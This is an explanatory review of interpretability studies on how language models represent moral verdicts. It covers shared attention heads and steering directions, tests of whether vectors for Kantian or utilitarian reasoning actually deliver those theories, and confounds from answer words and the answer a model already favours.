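In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 attention heads had a larger average effect on the moral sentences than on the neutral ones in the original pairs. Effects were 2.25 times as large on average, and the increase was so widespread that this comparison mostly picked up a general difference between the two sets. When Liga and colleagues compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the ratio fell to 1.03. The larger effect therefore came from the ending, the answer words or the descriptive subject of the neutral pairs, not from moral content.

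To remove such differences, they divided each head's effect by the total for the pair:

share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effects| of all heads

Suppose a model has four heads, whose effects are 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 on a moral pair and 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 on a neutral one. Every head has twice the raw effect on the moral pair, but its share of the total effect is the same on both (50% for the first head). A head's share would be larger on the moral pair only if its effect grew by a larger factor than the total.

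Liga and colleagues then computed

selectivity = average share on moral pairs / average share on pairs about other norms

for the ten heads together. A selectivity of 1 means that the heads do as much of the work for etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence as for morality.

Heads chosen on one set of pairs will tend to favour similar pairs even if they have no special function. To check for this, Liga and colleagues also selected ten heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the pairs about other norms. If the heads chosen on moral pairs favour moral pairs no more than the other heads favour the kind they were chosen on, the preference comes from how the heads were selected.

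### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

Across the 14 models, the selectivity of the original ten heads was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Before running the models on the new pairs, Liga and colleagues had decided to treat any selectivity between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful preference, and both intervals fall inside that range. This is stronger evidence against the moral reading because they had chosen the heads for their large effects on moral sentences.

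Without the word "morally", the ten heads still carried four to five times the share that ten random heads carried, so a response to that word doesn't explain the result either.

Other ways of measuring selectivity give similar results. Measured in log-odds instead of probabilities, it was 1.02 with the word and 0.98 without it. Against each of the four other norms separately, it stayed between 0.91 and 1.09. Heads chosen on the new moral pairs had a selectivity of 1.04 with the word and 0.99 without it. Heads chosen on the other norms favoured those norms by similar factors, 1.01 and 1.12.

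A small moral preference did appear, with a selectivity of 1.12, when the prompt left out the two opening sentences and was just the phrase followed by "is morally". But the selectivity was 1.08 when the prompt ended in "is socially", so most of this preference doesn't depend on the word "morally".

The evidence for equality is much stronger for the 14 models together than for any one of them. Eight models had individual intervals entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 with the word, and five did without it. The tuned Qwen2.5-7B's interval with the word ran from 0.60 to 1.27, which is consistent with a sizeable preference in either direction. No model's interval lay entirely above 1.25.

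The second reading, that the heads respond to judgments of conduct by any norm, was also too narrow. The ten heads carried about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about other norms than on the descriptive pairs. That difference seems to support the second reading, but the pairs also differed in subject, since the descriptive phrases were all about things and the others were about people doing something. Liga and colleagues wrote new pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a village raffle, and kept 58 of them after three language models had checked the labels.

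Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share on the raffle pairs as on pairs about norms. Nobody deserves praise for winning a raffle, so the heads appear to respond to what is good or bad for people generally. With "morally" included, their share on the raffle pairs was about halfway between their shares on norms and on things, so part of the difference may still depend on whether the phrase describes conduct.

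### How much of the verdict depends on these heads

Shares are based on absolute effects, so a head that helps the verdict on moral pairs and hinders it on etiquette pairs could have the same share on both. Ablation avoids this problem because it measures the net loss. Liga and colleagues replaced the ten heads' output with its average and measured how much of the gap between better and worse versions disappeared. The figures are medians over the 14 models.

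| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other norms | Descriptive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "morally" | 23% | 28% | 25% |
| Without "morally" | 18% | 21% | 14% |

Random sets of ten heads removed about 1% of the moral gap on average. In 10 of the 14 models, the located heads removed more of the gap than any of 20 random sets did. In two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B, averaging almost any ten heads removed the whole gap, so ablation provides little evidence about what the heads do in those two.

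The losses were similar in prompts that differed more from those used in the original search. Liga and colleagues measured the verdict in log-odds for these prompts, because the answer words may receive only 2 to 3% of the probability when the prompt doesn't ask for a judgment.

| Prompt | Loss on moral pairs | Loss on other norms | Loss with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase and "is", with no opening sentences | 24% | 22% | 3% |
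| A question asking if it is good or bad | 30% | 35% | 3–4% |
| The phrase and "is socially" | 37% | 35% | 3–4% |

They also tested sentences they had not written. They took 200 scenarios labelled acceptable from the ETHICS benchmark, such as training a large dog to shake hands, and 200 labelled unacceptable, such as smothering a baby. Ablating the ten heads removed 37 to 39% of the average difference in score between the two groups, depending on the prompt, while ablating random heads removed 1 to 3%.

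Despite this loss, the models still ranked the scenarios well. With "morally" in the prompt, the median AUROC fell only from 0.90 to 0.86. This suggests that the heads affect how strongly a model separates good conduct from bad more than they affect its ability to tell them apart. The experiment shows that the heads matter for moral verdicts on new text, but because every ETHICS scenario concerns morality, it doesn't show whether they matter equally for other verdicts.

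About three quarters of the gap on the new moral pairs survived the ablation, and a more specialised mechanism could be responsible for some of what remained. Liga and colleagues looked for one by selecting the heads whose share on moral pairs most exceeded their share on other norms. On fresh pairs, these heads had a selectivity of 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the model and prompt. But heads selected to distinguish two kinds of norm from the other two scored 0.9 to 1.7, so the search found no more specialisation for morality than it would for, say, etiquette and taste. Their results on attention and layers also showed little difference between moral pairs and other norms.

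### One direction for every kind of judgment

Liga and colleagues also tested whether a single direction can shift all these verdicts. They computed the difference in means between the better and worse versions on half of the pairs about conduct. For the held-out pairs, they then added this vector to the state at the last token, three quarters of the way through the network. This raised the scores of moral, other-norm and descriptive phrases in all 14 models. Adding the vector at its original length raised the score by 40 to 240% of the gap between a pair's two versions. At 100%, a model would rate mocking the crying child as highly as it had rated comforting the child.

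The direction computed from moral pairs alone and the one computed from other norms alone had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the model. A direction computed from descriptive pairs was nearly as close to them, at 0.62 to 0.88. Individual neurons showed a similar overlap. In the late layers, neurons' average change in activity from the better version of a pair to the worse one correlated at 0.70 to 0.94 between moral pairs and other norms.

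These findings strengthen the doubt that vectors contrasting good conduct with bad, such as those of Hu and colleagues, are specific to morality. Such a vector would probably also change the model's nonmoral judgments, such as how well a hedge is trimmed.

### Features that respond to the word "morally"

For seven of their models, Liga and colleagues examined 14 sparse autoencoders, whose features might be expected to isolate moral content better than whole heads do. In each, they found 37 to 222 features that distinguished moral sentences from neutral ones, but most of these responded to the end of the prompt. A phrase about a harvest activated them at 70 to 99% of the level of a moral phrase when "is morally" was added. Removing the word "morally" reduced the features' activity on moral phrases to between 1 and 33% of its previous level.

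Other endings show what the features respond to. The second column below gives the features' typical activity on moral phrases in the ten autoencoders at layer 7 or deeper. The third column comes from a separate search on the new pairs. It counts the autoencoders in which more features distinguished morality from other norms than distinguished any two kinds of norm from the other two.

| Prompt | Activity relative to "is morally" | Autoencoders that set morality apart |
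|---|---|---|
| "… is morally" | 100% | 12 of 14 |
| "… is ethically" | 79% | 7 of 14 |
| "… is socially" | 50% | 2 of 14 |
| "… is logically" | 31% | 0 of 14 |
| "Morally speaking, … is" | 18% | 9 of 14 |
| "… is" | 16% | 3 of 14 |

The original features barely respond when "Morally speaking" opens the sentence, so they mostly detect a word at the position where the researchers measure them. The features in the third column, by contrast, set moral pairs apart when a moral word appears anywhere in the prompt. The word may bring out moral content, or "morally" may only suit moral phrases better than phrases about tents and hedges. The etiquette pairs support the second explanation, since "socially" set them apart in five autoencoders and "morally" did so in none.

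The autoencoders reconstruct each state fairly well, but with "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 reconstructed the difference between a better and a worse version less accurately than if they had predicted no difference. There could therefore be moral features that these autoencoders do not capture.

### What remains specifically moral

The models can usually identify which standard applies. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences, then had them complete prompts consisting of a phrase followed by "is a matter of". Of the words for the five standards, the one each model rated most probable matched the human raters' choice on 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the examples, accuracy fell to between 54 and 76%.

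A linear classifier could also identify the standard from the output of the ten heads, with 83% accuracy when the prompt did not contain "morally". It did equally well on ten random heads. Information about the standard is therefore present in the heads that shape the verdict, but it is just as available in other heads, and it doesn't change how much these ten contribute to the verdict.

Liga and colleagues used a Jacobian lens to test whether this information affects the verdict. The lens estimates which words the model will favour, given its state at some layer, by replacing the remaining layers with a linear approximation. It also gives the direction in which the state must move to make particular words more likely. The researchers took the direction that favours moral words over words for the other standards, and removed it from the state, reversed it, or swapped it for another standard's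 direction.

In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, removing or exchanging the direction lowered the verdict on moral pairs by 2 to 11%, and the fall was specific to morality in seven of them. Descriptive verdicts fell by at most 2%. Verdicts about other norms fell by about half as much as moral ones in some models and not at all in the rest. The direction came from the model's vocabulary, not from the test pairs, so the researchers could not have accidentally tuned it to those pairs. But the specific effect appeared mainly when the prompt left out the word "morally", and it appeared in only one model when the prompt included the word.

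Other interventions gave effects of similar size. Without the word, setting a few hundred neurons that distinguish morality from other norms to their average activations lowered the moral verdict by 5 to 9% in four Llama models and left the other verdicts almost unchanged. However, tests on closely matched scenarios suggest that these neurons respond more to the situation described than to the moral standard.

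These percentages may understate how much the models rely on the moral standard, since Liga and colleagues changed the lens direction at one layer at a time and left the earlier tokens untouched. But interventions at the last token can have effects much larger than a few per cent. When the researchers reversed the direction of the favourable answer words three quarters of the way through Llama-3.2-1B, the verdict reversed completely for all three kinds of pair.

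### Moral value in ratings of grammar and price

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, also found that models mix different kinds of good, using a method without answer words such as "right" and "wrong". They took 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and wrote each at four levels of grammatical error. People's ratings of the morality and the grammar of these 68 sentences were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 in Gemma-3-27B.

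On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar score of −3.77, and one about paying for clean water in villages a 9.29. Its ratings of economic value showed a similar effect. When each sentence mentioned an unrelated object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, these ratings correlated at 0.73 with the model's moral ratings but at only 0.24 with actual prices. The confusion of morality with grammar occurred mainly in open models, but the confusion of morality with price also appeared in some closed models, including GPT-5.4 nano.

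Moral value affected Qwen2.5-7B's other ratings, but grammatical errors did not make it rate a kind act as less kind. Its moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at 0.05 with their grammar ratings. Although the effect on other ratings looks like the work of a general sense of good and bad, a single shared evaluation should produce effects in both directions. The one-way effect suggests that the model has a distinct moral signal, which also affects ratings where morality is irrelevant.

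Cho and colleagues then built a morality vector by subtracting the average state on harmful deeds from the average on virtuous ones. Reversing each state's component along this vector reduced the confusion. Removing the component had not given reliable results in their validation tests, so the evidence comes from reversal, the stronger intervention. This evidence also doesn't settle whether the vector is moral, because the high cosines that Liga and colleagues found suggest that a vector separating good deeds from bad ones may consist largely of general evaluation.

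### Short phrases with one-word answers

The findings of Liga and colleagues come from models completing short English phrases. The tuned models received the same plain text as the base models, without their usual chat format, and they were not asked to explain a judgment or act on one. When the models instead had to choose between options labelled A and B, the ten heads mattered more for moral pairs than every random set in fewer than half of the models. The claim about a shared evaluation is therefore best supported for verdicts that a model expresses in words such as "good" and "wrong".

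The size of the models tested also limits these findings. The results were similar from 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the patterns across heads in base and tuned versions were most alike in the larger models. But the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than these, and they typically reason at length before they answer. A model that writes out which considerations apply to a case could use information about the moral standard that has little influence on a single next word.

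### The reply from separate moral directions

Researchers who find distinct moral directions can accept that the same heads serve every standard, because one head can write different kinds of information along different directions. Suppose a head adds (3, 0) to the state for a cruel act and (0, 3) for a rude one, and later neurons turn either vector into the answer "bad". The head's share of the effect could be the same for both acts, and ablating it would weaken both verdicts. But the model would still represent cruelty and rudeness separately, and a researcher could steer one without the other.

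The high cosines between the directions for moral and other verdicts are the main evidence against separate moral machinery, but they don't rule it out. At a cosine of 0.72, the part of one direction perpendicular to the other still has 69% of the direction's full length, although an unknown portion of that is due to sampling error. The cosines also come from three quarters of the way through the network, where separate signals may already have merged into a common answer.

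Yu and colleagues have more direct evidence for separate directions, from larger models. They subtract scenes about social norms when computing their foundation vectors, so any disapproval that the moral and social-norm scenes share equally should cancel out. They also didn't choose their SAE features by comparing prompts that end in "morally" with prompts that don't, so the finding that features chosen that way follow the word doesn't apply to theirs.

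Subtracting conventional scenes from moral ones may leave some disapproval in the vector if the moral scenes are worse. Liga and colleagues built a similar vector by subtracting the average state on phrases about other norms from the average on moral phrases. Adding it to prompts ending in "is a matter of" made moral words more likely in all 14 models, by 6 to 39 percentage points. Adding it to prompts that asked for a judgment without the word "morally" lowered the scores of every kind of phrase, including descriptive ones. The vector therefore carried both a moral topic and a negative tone. The foundation vectors of Yu and colleagues could carry the same mixture. Having the steered models rate statements about manners and prudence would help show how much of the effect is moral.

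Both sides can cite Reblitz-Richardson's probes for six moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B. Each probe was trained to distinguish moral from neutral sentences, and their directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with each other, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The foundations are therefore distinct but share a component that the non-moral concepts lack. Reblitz-Richardson notes that this component could reflect emotional or evaluative content in general, because the study did not control for it. The results of Liga and colleagues make that explanation more plausible.

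Two experiments, one by La Cava and Tagarelli and one by Konrad and colleagues, found that pleasant but non-moral material did not have the same effect as good deeds or sympathetic framing. This counts against the view that verdicts come purely from general evaluation. Neither experiment included skilful or courteous conduct, the comparison that Liga and colleagues consider decisive, but both suggest that a model doesn't treat everything good alike when it makes a choice or answers a yes-or-no question.

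A model can also answer the new pairs correctly using only a general sense of good and bad, without the moral standard. Comforting a crying child is better than mocking the child, and checking a tent is better than forgetting it. Requiring raters to agree on a single class of standard made the pairs clean controls, but it also excluded many cases in which morality conflicts with something else. Returning a lost wallet when you can't pay the rent is honest but costly, and a blunt warning may be both rude and kind. To judge such cases, a model has to identify which consideration is moral and how much weight it deserves. If removing the moral direction still changed these verdicts by only a few per cent, the case for general evaluation would be much stronger.

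## Whether steering toward an ethical theory delivers that theory

Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism by the welfare it produces. The two disagree when a lie would save a life, but they often reach the same verdict for different reasons. For example, a Kantian may refuse to deceive a friend because deception treats the friend merely as a means, while a utilitarian may refuse because the lie would reduce total welfare.

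A model that condemns the deception could therefore be applying either theory, or neither. This makes ethical theories a demanding test of specificity.

### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun gave 64 dilemmas from two public collections to three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each dilemma came once with a neutral request for a decision and reasons, and once with an instruction that defined an ethical theory and asked the model to apply it. Xu and Sun used three methods to compute a vector for each theory from the difference between the model's layer 20 states under the two prompts. They added each vector at two strengths, giving six configurations per model, and tested these on eight other dilemmas, comparing each vector with its counterpart for the rival theory.

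A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every response for both theories. It gave 0 to 2 points each for the standard the response used, how well the response applied that standard to the case, and how well the standard supported the conclusion. The score is the sum of these points divided by six, so it ranges from 0 to 1. A response that only named a theory got no credit for applying it.

For a vector built for one theory, the target, Xu and Sun define

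selectivity = change in the target's score − change in the rival's score

specificity = target's score under its own vector − target's score under the rival's vector

They report the average specificity over the two theories, which always equals the average selectivity of the two vectors. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Condition (invented) | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
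| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Kantian prompt | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Utilitarian prompt | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.15, but the utilitarian vector raises it by 0.13, so the specificity for Kant is only 0.02. The specificity for utilitarianism is also 0.02 (0.62 − 0.60). The selectivities are 0.05 and −0.01, which average 0.02. The same calculation for the prompts gives 0.85.

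Averaging specificity over both theories guards against error from one vector being stronger than the other. Suppose the Kantian vector encourages all ethical talk more than the utilitarian vector does, adding an extra 0.10 to the Kantian score and 0.08 to the utilitarian score. Specificity is then 0.10 too high for Kant and 0.08 too low for utilitarianism, but the average is only 0.01 too high.

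Eight dilemmas could be too few to detect a small but real difference. Xu and Sun therefore set a margin of 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on the six-point rubric. They class a configuration as below the margin only if the upper end of its one-sided 95% interval is below 1/12 and a second statistical test agrees. An estimate of 0.02 with an upper bound of 0.05 would pass if the second test agreed, but the same estimate with an upper bound of 0.12 would be undetermined.

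### Prompts separated the theories and vectors did not

In all three models, every one of the six configurations fell below the margin.

| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of prompts that name a theory | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Selectivity of prompts that also define it | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Highest upper bound for any steering configuration | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pairs of vectors giving identical text, weaker dose | 20% | 19% | 59% |
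| Pairs of vectors giving identical text, stronger dose | 5% | 8% | 31% |

The prompts are a positive control showing that the models can reason by either theory and that the scoring can detect this reasoning. Xu and Sun repeated the test on 24 more dilemmas, using the stronger dose of vectors built from average differences. Over all 32 dilemmas, average specificity was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen.

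The most striking result is the responses that were identical under the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, because no scoring could tell them apart. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these differed from the unsteered response, so both vectors had changed the text in exactly the same way. In Qwen, most matched the unsteered response, which means only that neither vector had an effect.

That points to a weakness in the main experiment. Its stronger dose was a sixth to a half of the vectors' natural length, which is the length of the average difference between the instructed and neutral states. The perturbation ratio was 0.20 in Llama but only 0.05 in Qwen. In 14 of 15 cases that Xu and Sun examined, the total change in the two scores was below 1/12. Two vectors that barely change the scores are unlikely to differ in their effects by more than the margin, so the null result at these doses is weak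 evidence about what a stronger dose would do.

The scoring also makes it harder to tell whether steering delivers the theory. In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow school policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose the policy and mentioned fairness, due process and possible harm to an innocent student. The evaluator scored this response 0.83 for both theories, so either vector could raise its own theory's score by at most 0.17, though it could also have shown specificity by lowering the other score. With an instruction naming Kantian deontology, the response scored 1.00 for that theory and 0.00 for the other. Steering with either vector changed only a few words near the end and left both scores at 0.83.

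Xu and Sun had a second evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore part of the responses, and it put every configuration it scored in the same class as the first evaluator had. But the two evaluators' Kantian scores correlated only weakly, at 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 for their utilitarian scores. No human scored the responses. The large gap between prompts and vectors probably holds despite the evaluators' disagreement, but small differences in Kantian scores may be unreliable.

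### A request to apply some theory

The vectors themselves show why they behave alike. Any two vectors can be written as

v(Kant) = s + d

v(utilitarian) = s − d

where s is the part they share and d the part that separates them. The two vectors had a cosine of 0.85 to 0.90, depending on the model. For vectors of equal length with cosine c, the separating part makes up (1 − c)/2 of the squared length, which comes to 5 to 8%.

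Xu and Sun identify the shared part as a request to apply some theory. Its direction was much the same as that of the shift produced by an instruction to use an unnamed ethical framework, and less similar to that of the shift produced by a non-moral paragraph as long as the definitions. Virtue ethics and two contract theories also shared it. The shared part isn't particularly moral, because instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective had a shared part with a cosine of about 0.7 to the ethical one.

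This explanation would predict that vectors separate their targets better when the targets share less. Optimistic and pessimistic tones fit that description, with a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.5 between their vectors. Xu and Sun built and tested the tone vectors in the same way, at one and two times their natural length:

| Average specificity | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical theories, natural length | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
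| Ethical theories, twice the length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tones, natural length | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tones, twice the length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At twice the natural length, each tone vector moved responses towards its own tone, and the pair had 25 to 40 percent of the effect of tone prompts. The test can therefore detect a vector that works. This result also answers much of the objection that the steering was too weak, since the theory vectors did far less at the same multiples. Tone is an easier target, though, because optimism and pessimism are opposites that almost any sentence can express, while a Kantian argument takes several sentences and isn't the opposite of a utilitarian one.

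OLMo's 0.14 is a limited exception to the claim that the vectors are interchangeable. Both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, though the Kantian one lowered it more, and the steering was strong enough to degrade the responses.

### Steering along the difference

If the shared part is the problem, a researcher can leave it out and steer along d alone. At its natural length, d recovered about a tenth of the prompts' selectivity. A random direction as long as the theory vectors recovered just as much, because disturbances of that size tend to lower the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Steering harder along d recovered a quarter to four tenths before the responses lost too much coherence or accuracy, while a random direction of comparable length recovered at most an eighth. At eight times the natural length, every OLMo response reached the limit on response length.

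This is the study's best evidence that a vector can carry something specific to a theory. It's not secure, because the second evaluator scored the effect of positive-sign edits along d at or below zero.

Steering may fall short of prompting even with better vectors. Xu and Sun also tried adding the difference between the model's states under the two instructions for the dilemma being tested, but this recovered no more than the average vector did. They then replaced the state of the last prompt token, at every layer, with its state under the Kantian or utilitarian instruction. This reproduced the instruction's effect on the next word exactly, but the specificity of the responses that followed was at most 0.02. Changing the last token's state doesn't put the instruction in the prompt, where attention heads could use it for every later word.

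### Calibrated control of the theory a model names

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) report much better control. They set a utilitarian weight between 0 and 100%, with the rest going to deontology, and the models' preferences followed it closely. They tested three older chat models, Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B, on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

Yuan and colleagues first look for layers where the same attention heads carry information about both theories but different neurons respond to each. They find the heads with probes, and they find the neurons by measuring how closely each neuron's input weights match the output vector for the word "utilitarianism" or "deontology". They then block the signal from the shared heads to the neurons for the unwanted theory.

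In Llama, blocking alone raised the utilitarian share from 62% to 84%, while blocking the utilitarian neurons instead lowered it to 20%. In Vicuna, the setting meant to favour utilitarianism lowered the share from 81% to 61%.

For finer control, Yuan and colleagues record the states under each kind of blocking and extract a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d at each of these layers. While the model writes, they make the smallest change Δh to its state h that satisfies

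(d − u) · (h + Δh) = ln(deontological weight / utilitarian weight)

For a utilitarian weight of 80%, the right side is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If the state currently leans towards deontology by 0.6, the update has to move it 1.99 the other way. A fixed steering strength would add the same amount whatever the starting point. This formula fixes only the internal projections, so whether the output follows is a question for the experiment. These are the average results in Llama:

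| Requested utilitarian weight | Steering | Weights stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| 80% | 82.7% | 99.0% |
| 60% | 62.1% | 76.4% |
| 50% | 51.1% | 36.8% |
| 40% | 40.7% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 0.4% |
| 0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Steering was much better than prompting at hitting intermediate weights, but prompting did just as well at the two ends, where a user wants only one theory. Vicuna followed the weights less closely, and only after Yuan and colleagues blocked the less-favoured theory.

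The percentages measure which theory the model names. The prompt tells it to give a verdict and then one sentence of explanation that begins "From a", followed by the name of one of the two theories. The utilitarian share is

P("utilitarianism") / (P("utilitarianism") + P("deontology"))

computed from the first token of each name, at the word after "From a". This score can't register an edit that strengthens both theories, since the two shares always add up to 100%. A result of 60% also doesn't mean that the model weighed welfare at 60% in its argument. Each response names a single theory, and the weight sets how readily the model names it.

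Yuan and colleagues asked people whether each explanation matched the theory it named. The match rate was 81% for Llama and 85% for Vicuna, on 100 responses each. The explanations therefore usually fit the theory they name, but the steering may not have produced the reasons in them. Once the model has written "From a utilitarian perspective", those words are part of its context and can guide the rest of the sentence, much as an instruction would. Inserting the words by hand into an unsteered response and having people rate the result would show how much the steering adds.

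Another of their tests does not depend on the theories' names. The model had to answer A if rights and duties should never be violated, and B if overall welfare should come first. It chose B in 88% of runs at a requested weight of 80%, 47% at 50% and 13% at 20%. This suggests that the edits affect more than the two names. But the test repeated one question 495 times, always with deontology as A, so edits that pushed the model towards the letter B would produce the same pattern.

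The two studies are compatible. Xu and Sun's main vectors contrast a theory with no theory, while Yuan and colleagues contrast one theory with the other, which removes much of what the two theories' vectors share. Yuan and colleagues also change the state at many layers at once and block individual neurons. The competing-target test covers neither method. Its closest comparison, adding vectors at three layers, had an effect like that of adding a stronger vector at one. The edits in *Where Paths Split* may therefore produce a theory's reasoning, but a score based on naming one of two theories cannot establish that they do. The framing direction in *Rule vs. Consequence* has not passed this kind of test either.

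### Distinct directions with interchangeable effects

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reaches a similar conclusion on a larger scale, testing six moral systems in 13 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each moral system has its own direction, but all the directions lie in a small shared subspace, which the paper calls an endorsement subspace. Researchers can substitute one direction for another when they intervene.

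Two directions can be distinct but still interchangeable if later layers respond mainly to what they share. Suppose the Kantian direction is (1, 0.3) and the utilitarian direction is (1, −0.3). A probe can separate them by the sign of the second number. If the output depends only on the first number, adding either vector has the same effect. If the output is instead the first number plus 0.2 times the second, the effects are 1.06 and 0.94. The paper reports a broadly similar asymmetry, with the substitutions working differently for different targets.

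*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) provides evidence that the theories are distinct in this sense. Xu and colleagues trained probes for five ethical frameworks in six models. Deontology probes worked to some extent on scenarios about virtue, while probes for commonsense morality failed badly on justice. When the deontological and utilitarian probes disagreed about a scenario, the model's answers tended to be less certain. They caution that hard scenarios might cause both the disagreement and the uncertainty, and that the probes relied partly on the fixed wording of the test questions.

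What the theories share is less clear. An endorsement subspace would represent approval, like the direction Liga and colleagues used to shift both moral and non-moral verdicts. Xu and Sun's shared part seems to represent a request for a certain kind of answer, and approval does not easily explain its similarity to economic and legal perspectives. Both accounts may be right about their own vectors, since what an instruction adds to the model's state may differ from what the model uses to approve or condemn an act.

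### An experiment on conflicting verdicts

Xu and Sun scored the reasons that models wrote, and Yuan and colleagues scored the theory that models named. Neither study measured whether steering changes models' verdicts on cases where the theories conflict, which would be the most direct test of whether a model has started to apply a different theory.

Such a test needs two kinds of dilemma. In one, utilitarianism permits an act that Kantian deontology forbids, such as lying to save a life. In the other, utilitarianism forbids an act that Kantian deontology permits or requires, such as keeping a promise at a heavy cost to other people. A utilitarian edit should make the model more willing to approve the lie and less willing to approve keeping the promise. A general push towards approval would raise approval of both acts, and there is no reason to expect greater interest in ethics to move the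 two in opposite directions.

Researchers could test Yuan and colleagues' edits this way in current models, with the matching Kantian edit as the control and prompts for each theory as the standard of success. The responses should not name a theory, and people who don't know which edit was used should score the reasons for both. If the two edits moved the verdicts in opposite directions and changed the reasons to match, at strengths that left the text coherent, that would be good evidence of control over the theory itself. If both edits moved the verdicts the same way, while prompts for the two theories still produced different verdicts, then *Where Paths Split* would have shown control over little more than the theory's name.

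## Whether steering changes the moral concept or only the answer words

Many steering experiments measure a model's verdict by a few fixed words, such as "Yes" and "No" or "acceptable" and "unacceptable". A vector that makes a model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question will also make it more likely to answer "Yes" to moral ones. A researcher who asks only moral questions can't distinguish this effect from a change in moral judgment.

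### How one vector can raise "Yes" for every question

A model stores one vector u for each word in its vocabulary, and together these vectors form its output matrix. The judgment direction is u(Yes) − u(No), so adding a vector v to the final state changes the logit gap by

change in gap = (u(Yes) − u(No)) · v

Leaving aside the model's rescaling of the final state, this change is the same whatever the question was.

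Suppose the state consists of two numbers, the vector for "Yes" is (1, 0) and the vector for "No" is (−1, 0). The gap is twice the first number. The question "Is it acceptable to read a friend's diary?" leads to the final state (−1, −1), and "Is Lyon the capital of France?" leads to (−1, 0). Both gaps are −2, so the model answers "No" to both. Adding (1.5, 0) raises both gaps to 1, so the model now answers "Yes" to both. The second number, which holds the model's evaluation of the act, is still −1 for the diary question.

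Researchers usually steer at an earlier layer, and later layers can respond to the added vector. Suppose the earlier states are (0, −1) for the diary and (−1, 0) for Lyon. A later layer adds the second number to the first if the question asks whether an act is acceptable, subtracts it if the question asks whether the act is wrong, and ignores it if the question is factual. The table shows the resulting gaps.

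| Question | No steering | Answer-word vector (1.5, 0) | Moral vector (0, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it acceptable to read a friend's diary? | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Is it wrong to read a friend's diary? | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Is Lyon the capital of France? | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The two vectors have identical effects on the first question. Their effects differ on the second, because the answer-word vector makes the model call the same act both acceptable and wrong.

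In practice, steering vectors probably mix a moral evaluation with a readiness to answer "Yes". At the last token of a question, the model's internal state already reflects the coming answer, so a difference in means between acceptable and unacceptable acts can capture both. For instance, the framing direction that Konrad and colleagues found in Gemma-3-4B aligned with "True" and "False" as well as with "Yes" and "No".

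The framing direction in *Rule vs. Consequence* may also mix moral content with the answer words. The standard questions ask whether an action is acceptable, so "Yes" always means approval. The direction is almost uncorrelated with the correct answers, but Qwen2.5-7B gave many wrong ones, so the direction could still correlate strongly with the answers the model was about to give. On permissive items, the framing direction moved the gap about twice as far as an equal dose of the direction Shi trained to separate acceptable from unacceptable acts.

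### Vectors that follow the model's existing preference

A vector can also miss its concept without favouring any particular word. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that vectors for concepts such as correctness largely track which answer the model already finds more probable. (They are a different team from the one that studied moral foundations.)

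The mass of an answer is the total probability of all the continuations that lead to it. If a model has a 30% chance of reaching the answer "12" by one line of working, a 25% chance by another, and no other way to reach it, the mass of "12" is 55%. For multiple-choice questions, the masses come from the logits of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options.

A competent model usually assigns more probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, so a vector for "correct minus wrong" tends also to be a vector for "probable minus improbable". To separate the two, Yu, Li and colleagues sorted questions by whether the base version of Gemma-3-4B assigned more probability to the correct or the wrong answer. The questions came from two benchmarks, BBQ for social bias and SafetyBench for safety. For each benchmark, they took only the questions where the correct answer was more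 probable and averaged the difference between the model's states at the end of the correct answer and at the end of the wrong one.

They then added the vector while the model scored the full text of each option. On new questions, the vector raised the log-probability per token more for whichever answer began with more probability mass, whether that answer was correct or wrong.

A vector that strengthens existing preferences would behave this way. Suppose it multiplies the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities by 1.5. A correct answer that starts at 70% would rise to 78%, while one that starts at 30% would fall to 22%.

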